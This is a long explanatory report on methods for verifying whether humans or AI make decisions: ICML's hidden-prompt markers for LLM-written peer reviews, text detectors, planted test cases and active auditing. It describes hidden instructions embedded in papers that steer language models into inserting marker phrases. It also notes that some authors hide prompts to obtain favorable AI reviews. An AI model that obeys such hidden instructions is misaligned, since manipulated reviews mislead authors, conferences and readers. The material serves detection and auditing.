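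The researchers applied their calculation to test requests, using the callbacks from the Fortune 500 experiment. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). This is weak evidence that people made the decisions, because some of the companies probably used screening software from different vendors. The researchers also had to treat résumés as the same applicant if they shared a name and a few other features, even though details such as the home address differed. Software that weighed those details could have scored the résumés differently.

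Bommasani and colleagues could observe the software's recommendations directly because pymetrics agreed to share its data and gave up any right to edit or veto the research. The vendor also ran about 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models, which showed how each would have fared at positions they never applied for. The researchers learned more about the software this way than they could have from thousands of test applications, but they could not see how hiring managers used the recommendations. They think employers very likely rejected the people whom the software did not recommend, because each position received 2,404 applications on average. They also warn that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

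## Hidden phrases in conference papers that exposed AI-written reviews

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before publication. Large computer science conferences publish full papers and depend on thousands of reviewers, many of whom now use language models. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its reviewers from using them and hid instructions in the papers to find out who used them anyway. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference had 24,661 submitted papers, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and 17,886 reviewers.

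This is a real rule requiring humans to make the decisions, and the people who made it actively tested whether it was followed. The papers were genuine, unlike the fictitious résumés in hiring experiments, so the test took up no extra time.

### Two rules and who agreed to them

ICML banned all use of language models in reviewing in 2025. Before the next conference, the organizers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). In the second of two small surveys, about 40% of the 74 respondents strongly preferred to review under a ban, and about 30% under a policy that allowed some use. The organizers therefore adopted two policies.

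Policy A prohibited any use of language models, except inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use models to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to delegate their judgment. Under ICML's published policy, they could not, for example, ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or for an outline of the review. Policy B is close to an ordinary rule that humans must make the decisions, while Policy A is stricter because it also forbids help with the wording.

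Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and they did so for 7,041 papers, or 29% of the main track. In return, they had to be willing to review under Policy A themselves. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16% chose Policy A, 34% chose Policy B and half accepted either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. Kim and colleagues mention 486 reviewers who joined late and had to follow Policy A's ban, but almost everyone else under Policy A had accepted it in advance.

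### Two phrases for each paper

The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the paper's file, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in their reviews. Software then searched each review for the two phrases assigned to that paper. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only commenting on it.

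In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organizers thought they might catch only the most careless violations, because a reviewer who expects such a marker can avoid it and the method was public for almost the entire review period.

They still flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, and deleted all of them. They also dismissed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted their remaining reviews.

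ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a reviewer of other papers, and 398 of the flagged reviewers had this role. The organizers rejected the 497 papers that had named them, about 2% of all submissions. This was the heaviest penalty, and it affected coauthors whether or not they knew what their colleague had done.

A flag shows that the reviewer gave the paper to a language model and used its output, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer or the model formed the judgment. The reviewer may have read the paper closely, written notes and asked the model to turn them into prose. Agarwal and colleagues say that they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They did not need to, because Policy A banned any use of a language model.

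The same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, and the organizers took no action. Policy B let reviewers upload a paper to a model and use it to polish their reviews, so the two phrases might have come from permitted use. A verifier can use a marker to enforce a complete ban on AI, but needs other evidence, such as planted cases, if the rule allows AI help and only requires a person to make the judgment.

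### How much the marker missed

Kim and colleagues measured language model use in two other ways, and both gave much higher figures. They ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under Policy A as human-written. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under Policy A admitted using a language model.

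Neither figure measures violations exactly. Policy A tolerated grammar checkers, which can affect Pangram's result. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly on 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram then classified 11 of them as mixed. The survey was voluntary and left out reviewers the marker had caught, so it may understate violations. It also counted uses that leave no trace in a review, such as asking a model to explain a proof. Still, the 1.5% is clearly a minimum and probably far below the true share.

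An observer who saw only scores and acceptances could not have told which policy the reviewers were under. Of the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to Policy A and left 15,191 under Policy B. Pangram classified 58.8% of the reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for the others. But the conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

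### Why random phrases protect honest reviewers

The ICML test used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). A test that instead looked for words that language models use often and people use rarely would wrongly flag every review by someone who naturally writes that way, even if its average false positive rate were, say, one in a thousand. The way people write also changes, partly because they read so much AI-written text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how people write now.

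Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by having the organizers choose the marker at random. Suppose that a person writes a review without seeing the hidden instruction, and that it happens to contain some phrases from the dictionary. Because the organizers' draw has nothing to do with the review, each phrase in the dictionary is equally likely to be the marker. The chance of a false positive is therefore:

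P(false positive) = dictionary phrases in the review / phrases in the dictionary

The organizers do not have to assume anything about how people write, because they can count the dictionary phrases in each review.

The formula also shows why ICML used two phrases. Suppose each of the 53,000 reviews under Policy A contained eight phrases from the dictionary (an invented figure). A single-phrase marker would then flag about 2.5 honest reviews on average (53,000 × 8 / 170,000). With two phrases, a false positive requires both. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs, and eight phrases form 28 pairs, so the chance of flagging even one honest review is at most 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. This happens to match the family-wise error rate that Agarwal and colleagues report for the real test.

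Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, as the Fortune 500 experiment did for its 108 companies, would have been useless here. Rao and colleagues tried this correction on 10,022 reviews from an earlier conference. One of their markers was an invented citation with a random surname and year, drawn from 109,989 possibilities, so the probability of a chance match was 1 in 109,989. To keep the family-wise error rate at 1%, that probability would have to be below 1 in a million, so even a match would not have let the organizers flag anyone.

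Rao and colleagues instead add up the matches across all reviews. The 10,022 reviews contained about 320 of the possible citations in total, so the chance that at least one review contains its own marker by accident is at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%. Because this is below 1%, the organizers can flag every review that contains its marker. If the total is too high, they exclude the reviews with the most matches, or the most common phrases, before looking at which markers they drew.

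The researchers added 100 AI-written reviews with markers to the 10,022, and the test found all 100 with no false positives. It did equally well among 28,028 reviews from 2024. But when they used a list of only 1,000 technical terms, an average review contained more than four of them, and the researchers had to exclude so much that the test found at most four of the 100. A verifier therefore needs a long list of phrases that people rarely write.

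This protection against false accusations holds only if the marker can't get into a review without AI. A person who notices the hidden instruction and quotes it would also put the marker in their review, so the organizers read every flagged review. If developers train their models to ignore hidden instructions, the test will catch fewer violators but won't increase the number of honest reviewers accused.

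### Text detectors on the same task

Text detectors such as Pangram observe passively, estimating from the finished review whether a model wrote it, without needing hidden text. To test them, Saha and colleagues started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had chatbots. They then had language models write new reviews of the same papers, expand the main points of a human review into a full one, or polish a human review without changing its content.

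Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 98.3% of the reviews that a model had written on its own, and its competitor GPTZero identified 95.8%. GPTZero misclassified 1% of the untouched human reviews as AI-generated, and Pangram misclassified none. Both companies may have trained their detectors on these old human reviews, so the error rates could be somewhat higher on new human text.

The detectors misclassified polished reviews more often. Pangram classified 3.1% of them as AI-generated and GPTZero 3.4%, although a person had supplied all of the content. Pangram's rate was 0.5% for reviews polished by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.5% for those polished by a model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen series. Pangram also classified at least 1% of human reviews as AI-generated after the researchers machine-translated them into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. An international verifier would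 have to expect such errors, since many officials draft in one language and publish in another.

Open-source detectors did worse. The best one found only about 70% of the fully AI-generated reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. When the ICML organizers announced Policy B, they had already noted that permitting polishing would prevent them from using certain detection tools.

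### An example with 10,000 reviews

Suppose a conference that lets reviewers polish their writing with AI receives 10,000 reviews. Language models wrote 500 of them, and people wrote the rest, 2,000 with AI polishing and 7,500 without help. At the rates that Saha and colleagues measured for Pangram, the organizers would find about 490 of the 500 violations and wrongly accuse about 60 of the reviewers who only used AI for polishing. With GPTZero, they would also accuse about 75 people who had used no AI.

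Now suppose the organizers use a marker instead. If half of the violators upload the paper to a model and paste in its review, and the model follows the hidden instruction 80% of the time, the organizers catch 40% of violators, or 200 people, and accuse almost nobody wrongly.

The detector's errors matter more when violations are rare, because the number of wrongly accused reviewers stays the same while the number of real violators falls.

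| AI-written reviews | Method | Violations found | Wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Detector | about 490 | about 60 | 11% |
| 500 | Marker | 200 | almost none | close to 0% |
| 50 | Detector | about 49 | about 60 | 55% |
| 50 | Marker | 20 | almost none | close to 0% |

With only 50 violations, most of the detector's accusations would be false.

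The detector is better for estimating how common AI-written reviews are. It flags 550 reviews in the first case, which is close to the true figure of 500. The marker flags 200, and the organizers can calculate the true figure from that only if they know it catches 40% of violators. They can measure how often models follow the instruction, but not how many reviewers paste in the output. Estimates from hidden text in résumés have the same limitation.

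The comparison also depends on the rule. If the conference banned all use of language models, the 2,000 polished reviews would be violations too. Pangram classified about a quarter of such reviews as mixed or AI-generated, so the organizers would find roughly 1,000 of the 2,500 violations, with hardly any false positives. A marker would add little, because a reviewer who only wants help with the wording doesn't need to give the model the paper. A strict ban is therefore easier to enforce with a detector than a rule that permits polishing, though the detector would still miss most of the polishing.

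### The disputed estimate for ICLR 2026

Researchers had already studied whole conferences with passive methods. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Their method estimates the share across a large body of text without identifying which individuals used AI.

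A later and far more controversial estimate came from Pangram's developers, who analyzed the reviews that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published for its 2026 conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated. As a check, the company had run its detector on reviews from 2022, and it mistook none of them for fully AI-generated.

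Saha and colleagues think the 21% may be too high. In their tests, a model expanded a person's main points into reviews, and Pangram classified more than 90% of these as AI-generated instead of mixed. The company's check could not reveal this error because hardly any reviewers wrote with AI in 2022. The figure is probably a fair estimate of how many reviews a model drafted, but not of how many reviewers let the model judge the paper.

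Emi also supports the more serious reading by pointing out that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, which should not happen if reviewers had only used AI to express their own opinions. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous, or may have received better papers. The randomized comparison at ICML gives some reason to doubt Emi's argument, since reviewers there used AI more under Policy B and the scores barely changed.

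The ICLR organizers used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely. Because of the risk of false positives, they said they would act only if a senior member of the program committee found concrete evidence, such as references to nonexistent papers.

### Papers that NeurIPS rejected

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) went further in 2026 and rejected papers mainly on a detector's results. This case involved AI use by authors instead of reviewers. The conference's track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions to the track, or 18.4%, and ask authors for evidence that another 123 followed the rule.

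Pangram divides a paper into passages and reports the share that it classifies as AI-generated. The organizers shortened the passages to about 100 words so that a few AI-written sentences would not count against a long stretch of text. They rejected 77 papers because Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages. They rejected another 79 that had at least 80% flagged and met a further condition, such as having an author who already had another rejected paper, and 22 that had at least 50% flagged and whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

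The organizers tested Pangram, the detector, before relying on it. In each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, it classified fewer than half of the passages as AI-generated. They also had a language model edit passages from ten such papers in permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of the results. This second check is weak because, even if one author in twenty wrote in a way that set off the detector after copy-editing, a sample of ten would include no such author 60% of the time.

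Saha and colleagues think the rejections are consistent with their results. An error rate of about 3% per passage would produce only one or two false positives in a polished paper of 50 passages, far below the threshold. This assumes that the errors are independent. If an author's style misleads the detector in one passage, it may do so in many others, and Saha and colleagues have no evidence on how often that happens. A random marker would avoid this problem, but the organizers could not have used one because the authors wrote their papers before the conference sent them anything.

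To save the other 123 submissions, their authors had to supply earlier versions from before and after they used AI, and show that the AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS argued that authors who use AI extensively should keep such records, because the research community should not have to work out whether they used it carefully. A treaty could likewise require organizations to document how they reached a decision. But authors who had followed the rule could not prove it if they had kept no drafts.

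### Objections to the hidden prompts

In 2026, NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Its handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unsanctioned language models because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers discovered the instructions and protested publicly.

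Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that using the trap means presuming bad faith. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," he wrote. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that might filter out some problematic submissions but would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

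Auer also described a more concrete harm. He found hidden text in a paper, assumed the authors had put it there, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it online. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide instructions to obtain favorable AI reviews. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that such prompts have reached published papers. The NeurIPS committee said it told reviewers who asked about hidden prompts not to penalize the papers, but a reviewer who lowered a score without asking would not have received that message.

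Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible". The prompts had identified hundreds of reviewers who broke the rule, and Shah reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of colleagues copying reviews from a chatbot. Shah is not a neutral judge, because he helped develop the method and write several of the studies of it. He makes a convincing case that the method works, but he does not answer Auer's point about blameless authors. ICML could defend itself better against the charge of bad faith, because nearly all the reviewers it tested had been free to decline the ban.

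According to The Transmitter, the phrases required at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the conference used a few common phrases throughout instead of drawing rare ones for each paper, Rao and colleagues' argument that honest reviewers are unlikely to be falsely flagged would no longer hold. The committee declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the prompts less effective.

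### From a conference to an organization

For a verifier, the main attraction of a marker is that it requires very few test requests. A tester may have to send well over a hundred applications to detect a difference in callbacks at a single employer. But suppose an office uses a language model to write free-text replies, and a marker appears in 40% of them. If the replies are independent, six requests would reveal the AI with a probability of 95% (1 − 0.6⁶), and the risk of a false positive would be negligible. Sending more requests would not help if the office's software never follows hidden instructions. A marker is also useless if the office replies with a standard letter or only a yes or no.

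Permission was unusually simple at ICML because the organizers had made the rule, the reviewers had accepted it, and every paper passed through the conference's own system before reaching a reviewer. The organizers warned in the published policy that violations could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own papers, and they announced in December 2025 that they planned to use automated tools to detect the use of language models.

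A testing party under a treaty would have none of this control. It could put markers in fictitious requests if the host state tolerated them. To mark real applications, as ICML marked real papers, it would need access to the application system, and the host state would have to let a foreign or international body alter its residents' applications.

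## Planted, repeated and borderline cases that check whether a person is judging

A marker can show that a language model processed a document, but not whether the official who signed the decision considered it. Airports have a similar problem with security officers, who look at many X-ray images and almost never see a bomb. People miss more threats when threats are rare.

Many airports use threat image projection, which regulators in many countries require. The X-ray system inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. It then tracks each officer's hit rate, the share of planted threats that the officer finds. Officers also get feedback that their ordinary work hardly ever provides. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

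Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that security officers at one European airport detected 88% of planted threats on average. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% and 90%. An officer who detects 88% of planted threats would miss three in a row only 0.2% of the time (0.12³), while an officer who waved every bag through would always miss all three. Three planted threats are therefore enough to tell these officers apart. Nobody could measure the detection rate from real bags alone, because nobody knows how many real threats the officers missed.

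The images have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them, and 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Officers might learn to look for badly merged images instead of weapons, which would raise their hit rates without making anyone safer.

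The method also works only if the officer has to find the threat unaided. If detection software drew a box around every planted gun, an officer who looked only for boxes would have the same hit rate as an attentive one.

### Blind tests at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence mainly for the city's police, has planted invented cases among its real ones since 2015. A quality division separate from the laboratory sections prepares them. For a drunk-driving case, the division buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, invents a driver and fills in the police form. For a fingerprint case, it uses the prints of staff volunteers, which are in the local police database under false names.

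*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division had submitted 973 cases by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily. Forty of these were second opinions on firearms that the examiners knew were part of the program. Analysts recognized 51 of the other 861 as tests, or about 6%. In the seized drugs section, they recognized 11%.

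When a result differed from the expected answer, the division traced the difference to its own preparation. In one case, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, and the analyst was right because the division had contaminated the sample. A tester who plants a case should therefore check the expected answer before accusing anyone.

The tests also exposed lapses of attention. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a marked box requesting a fingerprint search, and the laboratory added a third check.

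Analysts recognized tests by small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold one. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar". The division began writing forms more messily, sometimes with the other hand. It also gives analysts a gift card for each test they identify and charges them $1 for a false alarm, so it learns which details reveal the tests. An organization that resented being tested would have reason to keep what it noticed to itself, and the tester would not know how many of the results to trust.

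The fingerprint tests show how software can determine the result even when a person examines the case carefully. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) describes 376 prints that the division planted in 144 cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but for 41% of the prints they reported no match although the right person was in the database. The examiners were rarely at fault, because the search software that lists candidates for them to compare often left out the right person. When the list included that person, examiners missed the match only twice.

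Someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that the examiners were not paying attention. To judge whether an official is paying attention, the tester has to know what the software showed that official.

### Why announced and unannounced tests give different results

Accredited forensic laboratories must also take announced tests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on the main commercial tests in firearms examination are usually 1% or less. The tests are easy, and the president of the company that sells them has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Examiners also know when they are taking one, because the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors, including both false matches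 and missed matches, on samples disguised as routine work than on announced tests.

Announcing a test can also cause errors. In a 2023 commercial test, 280 examiners compared test bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the test bullets. In the three difficult comparisons, they wrongly reported a match 19% of the time. Some had assumed the test must contain a match and made their best guess.

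*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that Houston's unannounced firearms tests produced no false matches among 143 pairs that came from different guns. But the examiners called 74% of those pairs inconclusive, and two examiners had to agree on every conclusion. The materials also differed from those in the 2023 test, so comparing the two shows only that announcement is one influence among several. Testers must also decide beforehand how to count inconclusive responses, such as when a caseworker asks for another document instead of approving or refusing a doubtful claim.

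If a rule requires people to make the decisions, an announced test would show whether officials can judge a case when they know someone is watching. An office that normally approves whatever the software recommends could give the test files to its most careful caseworker. Passing would therefore reveal little about how the office decides on an ordinary day, which only an unannounced test can show. A failure would still be informative, because the office would have failed while trying its best.

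### Errors that the software misses

An official who follows the software will catch every planted error that the software catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so an office that used several would probably miss few of them.

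All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A tester might therefore leave something out of a claim, such as the page that states the period a wage slip covers. However, Litvak's benchmark tested only AI systems, and careful people may miss omissions too.

Individual products have more specific weaknesses. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found about half of the numerical and mathematical errors planted in astrophysics papers, but only 9% of the errors in citations. A tester who knew that an office used this tool could plant faulty citations. Almost all the systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a planted error has to be fairly subtle to get past them, and an attentive person may then miss it too. The range of useful errors will probably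 shrink as models improve.

Testers may find it easier to exploit the way officials divide their attention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most said the tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose software rated candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on green candidates and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software alone had decided the red cases.

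A tester who sent this employer an excellent application would probably get a careful reading from a person and conclude that the employer kept the rule. The tester would learn more from an application that the software rates red but a person would value, such as one from a candidate with the right experience and an unusual career. If the employer rejects such candidates as often as weak ones, the manager is probably not reading their applications.

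The tester also needs to know how often attentive people accept bad advice. In an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a decision-support system sometimes gave participants a wrong recommendation. Members of the public changed their answer to match it in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this deference appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

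Knowing another person's answer can also sway people. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of second opinions on firearms evidence, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The study used real cases, so nobody knows which examiner was right. Advice from AI may have an additional effect. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarizes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it.

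### Repeated cases

People who judge the same file often disagree. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the noise audit, in which an organization has several of its professionals judge identical cases independently. At one insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average. If one set a premium of $9,500, the other might set one of $16,700. The company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

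Unusually consistent answers might indicate that a machine is deciding. Suppose a tester sends an office the same borderline claim ten times, with different names and minor changes, and each caseworker has a 60% chance of approving it. If ten different caseworkers decide, the chance that all ten claims get the same answer is only 0.6% (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰), so ten identical answers would suggest that the office follows a fixed procedure.

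The claim has to be one that caseworkers would disagree about. If each caseworker has a 95% chance of approving it, all ten copies get the same answer 60% of the time. Consistent answers may also come from a written checklist, or from one caseworker who handled every copy. Staff may also notice the repetition. In Houston, two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample and saw that their measurements were almost identical. Supervisors there now give similar tests to analysts who do not sit together.

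Language models weaken the inference further. Older decision software gave the same output for the same input, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may approve a claim one day and refuse it the next. Operators can reduce this randomness, but small differences in wording between the claims may still change the answer. A model that approved 60% of the copies would produce the same mixture as the ten caseworkers. An office that switched between models would give even more varied answers, since Litvak's systems differed in which errors they found. Mixed answers are therefore no evidence that people made the decisions.

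The names on the letters could be more useful. Noise audits find that people disagree partly because some are consistently stricter than others. If caseworkers judge for themselves and receive claims at random, approval rates should differ depending on who signed. If they all follow one language model's recommendations, their rates should be about the same, even if the model's answers vary. This is an inference from noise audits, which researchers designed for another purpose.

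Some evidence suggests that judges who receive algorithmic advice still differ from each other. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, while several other studies found that judges often overrode such recommendations. In another study, some of the 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, perhaps because they were better at using information it lacked.

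A tester needs about 40 borderline claims per caseworker to distinguish one who approves 70% from one who approves 40%, according to the sample-size formula for résumé audits. That is too many fictitious claims for most offices. But where an authority publishes decisions with the official's name, an observer could compare approval rates without submitting any claims. Similar rates could mean that AI is making the decisions, or that good training has made the officials more alike.

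### Borderline cases

Testers use borderline requests to find where an organization changes its answer. Suppose an office's software gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves those who reach a hidden cutoff of 0.62. A tester who can write applications with a chosen score can narrow down the cutoff by starting at 0.5 and halving the remaining range after each reply.

| Request | Score | Reply | Where the cutoff must lie |
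|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | refused | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | approved | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | approved | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | refused | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | refused | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | refused | 0.6094 to 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.6172 | refused | 0.6172 to 0.625 |

After seven requests, the range that could contain the cutoff is 1/2⁷ wide, or less than 0.01. An observer who sees only real cases has to wait for some to fall near the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly, the highest refused score and the lowest approved score among 100 cases are each about 0.01 from the cutoff on average. The point halfway between them is within 0.01 of the cutoff 86% of the time, and the observer needs about 150 cases to raise that to 95%. To be ten times as precise, the tester needs three more requests, while the observer needs ten times as many cases. The observer would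 also have to know every real applicant's score, or the details that determine it.

Halving the range is slow if the office takes a month to reply, because the tester cannot write the next application until the previous answer arrives. Seven applications would take seven months, during which the office might change its software. The tester could instead send nine applications at once, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then nine more within the tenth that contains the cutoff. This requires 18 applications but only two months.

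The method also assumes that the office always treats equal scores alike. One inconsistent reply would make the tester search the wrong half of the range, so it helps to repeat requests near the end of the search. Repetition also shows how abruptly the office switches from refusing to approving as scores rise. Suppose the tester sends ten applications with a score of 0.61 and ten with 0.63, and the office refuses all of the first group and approves all of the second. If people were weighing each case, their chance of approving it might rise from 45% to 55% between the two scores, and they would produce this result less than once in 100,000 tests.

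Yet a sharp cutoff may come from a written rule that a person applies. Food-aid programs have income limits, and a conscientious caseworker refuses an applicant who is one dollar over. Even if software enforces the limit, the law may not treat this as automated decision-making. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports that the ICO's draft guidance excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set. A cutoff is more suspicious if it depends on a combination of details that no published rule mentions.

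Where the rules allow exceptions, the tester could submit an application just below the cutoff, along with a letter giving a good reason for an exception. If such letters never change the result, probably nobody is reading them. If they do change it, the reader could still be a language model.

### The theory of active auditing

Most decisions depend on more than one number. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a regulator that can send cases to a company's model, sees only its answers, and wants to measure a property such as the difference between its approval rates for two groups, with an error of at most ε. If the regulator chooses cases at random, the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε², because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. If the model belongs to a simple family and the data are suitably distributed, carefully chosen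 cases reduce this to about d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features the model uses. For an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 5, though both formulas leave out constant factors.

Choosing the cases well also makes it harder to cheat afterward. A company could pass an audit and then switch to a different model that gives the same answers to the regulator's cases. Yan and Zhang construct an example in which a company audited with random cases could change the difference in approval rates by up to 50 percentage points this way. They propose choosing cases so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same difference in approval rates. An office required to have people make its decisions could cheat similarly by giving people the kinds of cases testers usually send and leaving the rest to AI.

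Yan and Zhang's method is impractical for language models because they are too complex for a regulator to list all the possibilities. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use two simpler models that both fit the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. They then send the cases on which these two disagree most. In a test with a model they had deliberately biased, they measured the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. With a commercial model from OpenAI, they needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. Choosing cases this way helps much less when a tester needs only a rough answer. When they accepted an error of 0.05, the figures were 148 and 212.

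An organization might also falsify its answers during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, analyze a model owner that starts altering responses when the auditor's estimate begins to reveal unfairness. Their method still works if the probability of alteration is below one half, but needs more queries.

All of this research is about how a model behaves and assumes that a model is answering, but a verifier has to establish whether one is. If a simple formula predicts an office's replies almost perfectly, the office follows a fixed procedure, but a person might be applying it, just as a person might apply a single cutoff.

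### Testing human oversight directly

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and public administration. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to check compliance with these requirements in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

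An auditor with a checklist can easily find out whether staff have been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. But an organization can satisfy every item without its staff ever noticing an error. The employer with the red candidates, for example, would have passed a question about training.

The alternative to a checklist is an empirical test, in which staff oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether the staff detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. Langer and colleagues consider this better evidence but expensive, since it requires specialists and perhaps several studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running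 an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result.

Langer and colleagues also point out that some cases have no agreed right answer. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so researchers cannot always tell whether an official was right to override a decision. Planted cases can therefore test only matters of fact, such as what a wage slip shows, which leaves out many of the judgments that people most want humans to make. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

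Their empirical test resembles an announced forensic test, because the staff would presumably know they were in a study. ICO's *Human review* suggests a covert version as an optional measure. Organizations can run mystery shopping exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's contribution is meaningful. The ICO also expects organizations to log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. Such a log would help a tester who had planted a case find out what the official saw and did.

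### Tests that need the organization's help

An outsider can send planted, repeated and borderline applications without the organization's cooperation, if the law allows invented identities. But the outsider sees only the final answer, not what the software recommended.

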